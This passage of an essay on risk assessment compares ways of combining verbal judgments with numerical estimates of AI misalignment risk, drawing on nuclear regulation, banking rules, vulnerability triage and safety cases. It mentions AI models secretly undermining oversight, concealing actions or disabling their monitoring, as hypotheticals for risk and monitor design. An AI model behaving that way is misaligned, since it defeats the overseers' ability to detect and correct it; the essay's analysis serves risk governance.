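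Anthropic does use numbers for capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the August report's results of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Capabilities are easier to quantify than alignment because a model either completes a task or doesn't, and it can try thousands of them.

### An equation with words for terms

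In the August report, Anthropic also wrote misalignment risk as an equation. It separated misalignment it had already observed from severe misalignment it didn't know about, which might be pervasive or might appear only in certain contexts. Roughly, each kind contributes

P(misalignment exists) × expected harm if it does × P(nobody prevents the harm).

This is structured like a mixture estimate, except that Anthropic rated the terms in words. For known misalignment, the probability is high, because the company has seen examples, but the expected harm and the chance that safeguards fail are both low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the probability is "very low" and the chance that safeguards fail is "somewhat low".

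The equation improves on a single verdict because a critic can accept one term and dispute another. But nobody can calculate the total or tell which kind of misalignment contributes more. Suppose that "high" means 90% and "somewhat low" means 20%, that harm is measured as a fraction of the worst outcome, and that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause the worst outcome.

| Meaning of the words | Known misalignment | Unknown pervasive misalignment | Sum |
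|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" is 10%, "very low" is 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| "Low" is 1%, "very low" is 0.2% | 0.009% | 0.04% | 0.049% |

Both readings are reasonable English. Under the first, known misalignment contributes more than four times as much as unknown misalignment, and under the second it contributes less than a quarter as much. The sums differ by a factor of 22. A company deciding whether to spend its next million dollars fixing observed problems or searching for hidden ones would reach opposite conclusions depending on the reading.

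Several of the terms also depend on the same premise, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If they can't hide misbehavior, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, and its safeguards will probably catch any that appears. But if the models are able to hide it, the estimated probabilities of hidden misalignment and of safeguard failure are both too low, and the errors multiply. An analyst would need to estimate the risk separately for each case and average the two, weighted by how likely each case is, because defining "low" more precisely wouldn't correct the shared error.

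A number can suggest knowledge nobody has, as the agent company's 0.3 does, and this is a reason to give verdicts in words. But readers will supply their own readings of a verbal verdict, such as those in the table, and these will differ. Murray and colleagues add that a qualitative prediction is harder to prove wrong, and that only a number can be compared with a numerical limit. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody could check a verdict of "very low" against that limit.

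Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, signatories are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control. These estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company can submit a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore report the same risk in forms that regulators couldn't compare.

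### Grades for company safety

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. Murray and colleagues point out that these frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. A company can know that its model has crossed a threshold without knowing how much more likely a disaster has become. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize the frameworks for coarse categories, thresholds loose enough for companies to interpret as suits them, and too little outside oversight.

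Outside groups grade the companies' safety efforts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. SaferAI has rated how well companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risk. Such ratings mostly measure what a company has promised, disclosed and set up. They are AI's closest equivalent to the chemical industry's management audits, and an analyst might want to use them the same way, applying one risk multiplier to a company that earns a B and another to a company that earns a D.

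Nobody appears to have shown that better grades correlate with less harm. The audits had dozens of sites to compare, but only about eight companies build frontier models. With eight companies, a correlation between grades and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The strongest correlation shown in the survey of US nuclear plants was 0.45.

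Differences in disclosure would also distort the comparison. A company that reports its incidents openly will tend to earn a better transparency grade and have more incidents on record. Suppose one company has 30 serious incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 60 and reports 20%. The public record would contain 24 incidents for the first and 12 for the second, so the safer company would appear twice as dangerous. This could affect METR's collection of incidents, which came partly from companies' own publications and private reports.

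A grade also covers many practices that have little to do with any one accident. If a company moves from a D to a B by publishing a whistleblowing policy and a longer framework, its monitors catch no more than before. The METR researcher's work inside Anthropic is more useful to an analyst because it concerned a particular safeguard and could be repeated and the successes counted. The analyst could use that count to adjust the chance that a misaligned model's harmful attempts succeed, without changing the estimated risk from stolen passwords.

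## Keeping the judgment beside the number

A judgment can influence a decision even if it can't support a multiplier. The agent company could leave its expected loss at $10 million a year, record the alignment rating separately, and require managers to consider both before they approve the service. Nobody would have to convert words into a factor, the way API did with refinery audits. METR left its conclusions about rogue deployments in words, and a company can act on such conclusions as written.

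This approach suits judgments about what a calculation leaves out. An analyst can't assign a probability to a failure nobody has thought of, but can ask how much protection would remain if one happened.

### Requirements that a low estimate can't override

Owners of US nuclear plants need the regulator's approval for some changes to a plant's design or operation, and they can support a request with PRA. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out five principles for these requests. The change must comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption. It must be consistent with defense in depth and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in calculated risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterwards.

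Defense in depth means having several layers of protection. At a nuclear plant, the layers are a design that withstands hazards, systems that prevent damage to the reactor core, a containment for radioactive material, and measures such as evacuation plans. To show sufficient safety margins, an owner has to either meet approved engineering codes and the limits in the plant's safety analysis, or leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data.

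The NRC values defense in depth mainly because it protects against failures missing from the PRA. Suppose a plant has two backup generators of different makes, each of which fails to start with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0001. The owner wants to replace one with a copy of the other. The copy is equally reliable, so a PRA that treats the generators as independent shows no change. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance of an undiscovered defect that disables every generator of that make, the true probability that both fail is about 0.0011, 11 times the calculated figure. An engineer can object to the loss of diversity without knowing that the defect exists.

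The NRC acknowledges that it could have let owners drop measures that hardly reduce the calculated risk. It chose a stricter rule because of uncertainty, and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

The guide also restricts trade-offs that a total risk figure would allow. An owner who bundles several changes shouldn't offset more risk from fairly likely events with less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Nor should an owner rely too heavily on training or inspections to make up for weaker equipment. A similar principle at the agent company would prevent managers from removing payment limits because a reviewer had rated the agent's alignment "good".

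Reviewers still have to decide what counts as a "reasonable balance" between layers or an "excessive" reliance on training, and they may disagree. But the guide's seven considerations, which include shared causes of failure and human error, direct them to particular weaknesses. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five also combine fixed requirements with estimates. They caution that fixed guarantees are harder to obtain for AI, because developers don't design a model's internal workings by hand.

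### Safety culture and the color of a finding

The NRC also separates safety culture from calculated risk when it supervises operating plants. Its earlier methods relied on managers' overall impressions. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), senior managers decided which plants to put on a Watch List, but regional administrators could veto their decisions, and regions treated plants very differently. A listed plant usually shut down for a year or two, which could cost $250 million to $500 million. After complaints that these methods were subjective and unpredictable, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000.

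The current rules are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). Staff rate each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, from very low to high significance. Plants also report performance indicators, which have similar color bands. Both sets of colors determine a plant's column in the Action Matrix, a table that sets how closely the NRC supervises it.

Inspectors also label findings with a "cross-cutting area", a type of weakness that can affect many parts of a plant. The three areas are human performance, how well the plant identifies and fixes problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. If a technician ignores a procedure and leaves a valve closed, the color depends on the harm the closed valve could lead to, and the label records the human failing. The label doesn't change the color or the plant's column. But if people also ignore procedures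 for pumps and alarms, inspectors can see the pattern from the labels even when every finding is green.

The designers originally saw no need to assess culture separately because they assumed a bad culture would cause enough problems to show up in the findings and indicators. In March 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the head of its reactor vessel. According to the NRC, the plant identified its own safety culture as a root cause. The agency's commissioners then ordered closer attention to culture, and staff expanded the use of labels in 2006.

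A site now has a "theme" if it receives at least 20 human-performance findings in a year, or at least 12 findings about fixing problems. If the theme persists for three assessments in a row, the NRC opens a formal cross-cutting issue and follows up on it. If the issue continues, the NRC can ask the plant to commission an independent assessment of its culture.

### Warnings that plants could ignore

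The labels seem to contain useful information. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports an NRC team's analysis of data from 2007 to 2021. Among plants under the lightest supervision, 42% of those with 14 or more human-performance findings in a year moved to closer supervision the next year, compared with 18% of the rest. Of those with six or more findings about fixing problems, 43% moved to closer supervision, compared with 17% of the rest.

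These differences may not be due to culture. Inspectors labeled about 80% of green findings, so a plant with many labeled findings usually had many findings of every kind. The analysis may only show that plants with many small problems tend to have larger ones later. It also predicts closer supervision rather than accidents, so it wouldn't justify multiplying core damage frequency by 2.4, the ratio of 42% to 18%, calculated before those percentages were rounded.

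An unweighted judgment is easy to ignore. A 2014 review summarized by McKenna found that some plants had several formal issues open over several assessments and didn't appear to take meaningful action. It also found no link between formal issues and a plant's column. McKenna's team looked at plants that had reached the column for multiple or repeated serious problems, which had happened five times since 2006. In every case the team reviewed, the plant had declined partly because the program couldn't prompt early action on culture.

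The program worked better once a plant reached that column, where the NRC itself assesses the plant's culture. None of the five plants has since returned to that column or the one before it. With only five plants and no comparison group, the team couldn't show that the assessments were the reason, but it is plausible that operators take a judgment more seriously when it has consequences.

Fixed thresholds can also stop working without anyone deciding to abandon them. The NRC raised its thresholds in 2015, and by the time of McKenna's review it had opened no formal issues for human performance or problem-fixing under the new ones. Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC had changed how it screened them. A site that would once have had 40 human-performance findings in a year might now have 10, half the threshold, even if its culture had not changed.

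The commissioners disagreed about the program when they voted on *SECY-25-0045*, a staff paper proposing changes to it. Wright (2025), then chairman, called the program "too subjective" but wanted to keep some measure of culture because no other part of the oversight process provides one. Crowell defended the program as an early indication of declining performance. Marzano supported simpler labels but asked for more objective thresholds. In January 2026 the commissioners approved the simpler labels and told staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective method, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

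Two months later, in another of the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memos, the commissioners approved new criteria for screening findings. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. The rules issued in May kept the thresholds of 20 and 12, so formal issues may become even rarer. The NRC could instead flag the plants with the most findings relative to their peers. That method would still work if the screening changed, but it would flag some plants even if every plant had a good culture.

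### Banks that adjusted their capital

Banking regulators tried putting such judgments into the number. Under the advanced measurement approach in the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, a bank could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, which includes fraud, human error and computer failures. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence. Banks drew on their own loss records, other banks' losses, imagined scenarios, and "business environment and internal control factors", such as staff turnover or audit results.

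Banks commonly scored these factors and then raised or lowered the capital figure their model had produced. The rules sensibly required a bank to show that each factor affected risk, justify its weight, document the adjustments, submit them to independent review, and compare the results with actual losses over time.

The Committee proposed withdrawing the approach in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. It said that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied so widely that people couldn't compare the results. The replacement formula uses a measure of the bank's size based on its accounts, along with its losses over ten years unless national regulators choose to leave them out. It has no term for the quality of the bank's controls, but supervisors can still judge those separately and require more capital if they find them weak.

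The qualitative adjustments probably deserve only a small part of the blame, because the models gave very different answers without them. Suppose a bank has ten losses above $1 million a year, and the chance that one of these exceeds x million dollars is 1/xᵃ. The bank can expect one loss above x million dollars every 1,000 years when 10/xᵃ = 0.001, so

x = 10,000^(1/a).

This loss is $464 million if a is 1.5 and about $2.2 billion if a is 1.2. Ten years of records would contain about 100 losses, too few to distinguish reliably between the two values. A 20% adjustment for good or bad controls is small compared with this nearly fivefold difference in the loss.

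The adjustments did give banks another way to lower their capital that outsiders would find hard to check. They were also difficult to test against actual losses, since a bank might wait decades for a large enough loss. But the Committee criticized the internal models as a whole, so the end of the approach isn't good evidence against qualitative adjustments in particular.

### Describing how good the number is

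Another option is to report an estimate together with a judgment about the knowledge behind it. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, and his colleagues developed strength-of-knowledge ratings for this purpose. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and they understand the processes involved. It is weak if the assumptions are great simplifications, the data are poor, experts disagree, or they don't understand the processes. Anything in between is moderate.

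In 2013 Aven proposed a rule in which the ratings can only make the decision stricter. A risk above the acceptable limit is unacceptable whatever the rating. A risk below the limit is acceptable if the knowledge is strong. If the knowledge is only moderate, the estimate has to be below the limit by a large margin, and if it is weak, even a large margin isn't enough.

The agent company's 1% comes from a short history and disputed comparisons, so the knowledge behind it is weak. The same is true of most estimates for new AI systems, and a company that applied the rule strictly might never deploy a new system. It would need a way to learn more, such as a trial with few customers and tight limits on the agent's access.

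In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more detailed format called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the agent service, the numeral is 10, the unit is millions of dollars a year, and the spread might be a factor of five in either direction. The assessment is a judgment about the figure's reliability, for example that it is probably optimistic. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the figure, typically from 0 to 4 on criteria such as the quality of the data and whether anyone has validated the method. An untested figure based on informed guesses would get low scores.

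Pedigree scores are ordinal, so averaging them causes the same problems as averaging other ratings. People who calculate the environmental effects of products nonetheless often convert the scores into numbers that widen an estimate's range. This is safer than shifting the estimate, but it still needs evidence that low-scoring figures are wrong by as much as the wider range implies.

### Choosing an action without arithmetic

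Ratings can also lead directly to actions. Security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) in 2019 as an alternative to ranking software flaws by CVSS scores. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses a version with four questions. Are attackers exploiting the flaw, or has someone at least shown how to exploit it? Can they automate the attack? Would they gain partial or total control of the software? How much would an attack harm essential services and the public?

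The questions have three, two, two and three possible answers, giving 36 combinations. A decision tree assigns each combination one of four actions, from routine tracking to urgent repair. It assigns urgent repair if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control, and the public harm would be high. The answers can be ordinal because the tree doesn't add or multiply them.

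The designers still had to decide how much each answer matters in order to choose an action for each of the 36 combinations. But a critic can dispute the action for one combination without changing the others. Anyone can also check that a worse answer never leads to a less urgent action. The main drawback is size, since adding two questions with three answers each would increase the number of combinations to 324.

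### Arguments that a system is safe

Judgments that don't fit into a few categories can be set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the agent service, the argument might be that the model has no harmful aim, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that limits on its access would contain the damage if the monitors missed something. A manager who distrusts the alignment evidence can then ask whether the other two claims are enough.

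A safety case needs to be able to affect a decision. An AI developer could require a review of the safety case before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release, but these reviews would prevent little harm unless reviewers were willing to withhold approval.

A persuasive argument can also hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should draw on risk models instead of replacing them, because safety cases aren't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely harm is.

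Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar ways of combining uncertain evidence, and two used other approaches. The methods' developers had mostly supported them with examples that gave reasonable-looking answers. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

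Simple rules for combining confidence can give misleading results. Suppose an argument covers ten hazards, and the evidence gives 98% confidence that the company controls each of the first nine but shows that it doesn't control the tenth. The average confidence is about 88%, which sounds fairly good even though the system has a known, uncontrolled hazard. Multiplying the confidence levels gives zero, which is better here, but multiplying them for 100 independent claims that each deserve 99% confidence gives about 37%, even if most of the claims concern minor details.

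Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Their tests show that each method can fail but don't measure how often. The tests also don't show that people judge the arguments well when they read them without calculating anything.

### A rule for the agent service

The Watch List shows how inconsistently people can apply unweighted judgments, and the cross-cutting issues show how easily plants can ignore them. Managers can also cite a service's "good" alignment rating to justify launching it despite an unacceptable expected loss, and nobody can say how much the rating should count. The best reply to all three objections is to decide in advance how to use each judgment.

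Suppose the agent company's limit is an expected loss of $15 million a year. It rejects any service with a "poor" alignment rating, however small the expected loss, and any service above the limit, even if its rating is "good". The table compares this rule with multiplying the expected loss by 0.3 for a "good" rating and, say, 3 for a "poor" one.

| Base estimate and rating | Adjusted estimate | Decision using the multiplier | Decision using the rule |
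|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, "good" | $3 million | Approve | Approve |
| $30 million, "good" | $9 million | Approve | Refuse |
| $4 million, "poor" | $12 million | Approve | Refuse |

The rule requires some evidence, though less than a multiplier does. In the earlier mixture estimate, a model has a 3% chance of a harmful aim, the yearly chance of an incident is 30% if it has one and 0.2% if it doesn't, and an incident costs $1 billion. The expected loss passes $15 million once the chance of a harmful aim reaches about 4.4%. A "poor" rating therefore justifies refusal if it is at least 1.5 times as likely for a model with a harmful aim as for one without, so the company doesn't need to know whether the true ratio is 3 or 30.

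The words "whatever the expected loss" are harder to defend. If an incident would cost only $100 million, the expected loss passes the limit only when the chance of a harmful aim reaches about 50%. The rating would then have to be about 32 times as likely for a model with a harmful aim as for one without, and few reviews could meet that standard. The company might still want the absolute rule, because an agent with a harmful aim might find ways to do more damage than the analysts assumed. If not, it could exempt services whose access is too limited to cause a serious loss.

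The rule will also stop many harmless services. Suppose reviewers rate 60% of models with a harmful aim "poor", along with 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, they would stop about 67. Only 18 of those would have a harmful aim, and the reviewers would miss another 12 harmful models. With $1 billion at stake, refusing all 67 is still reasonable, because their average expected loss is about $83 million a year. But managers will see mostly false alarms, and reviewers who know that "poor" blocks a launch may start writing "fair" instead.

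To make that harder, the company can define "poor" by events that other people can check, such as a confirmed case of the agent concealing an action or disabling its monitoring. It can also copy how the NRC handles exceptions. NRC staff who want to depart from the actions in the Action Matrix have to explain why in writing and get approval from the agency's top staff official, who informs the commissioners. The NRC then publishes the decision. The exception can change what the NRC does about a plant, but not the plant's column in the matrix. Similarly, an agent company's chief executive could approve a launch despite a "poor" rating, but would have to sign a written explanation and send it to the board, and the rating would stay "poor".

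If several years pass without a "poor" rating, the company should find out whether its agents are well aligned or its reviewers have stopped using the word. It could test this by occasionally giving the reviewers logs from an agent that researchers had trained to misbehave. If they rate that agent "fair", the rule wouldn't have stopped it.
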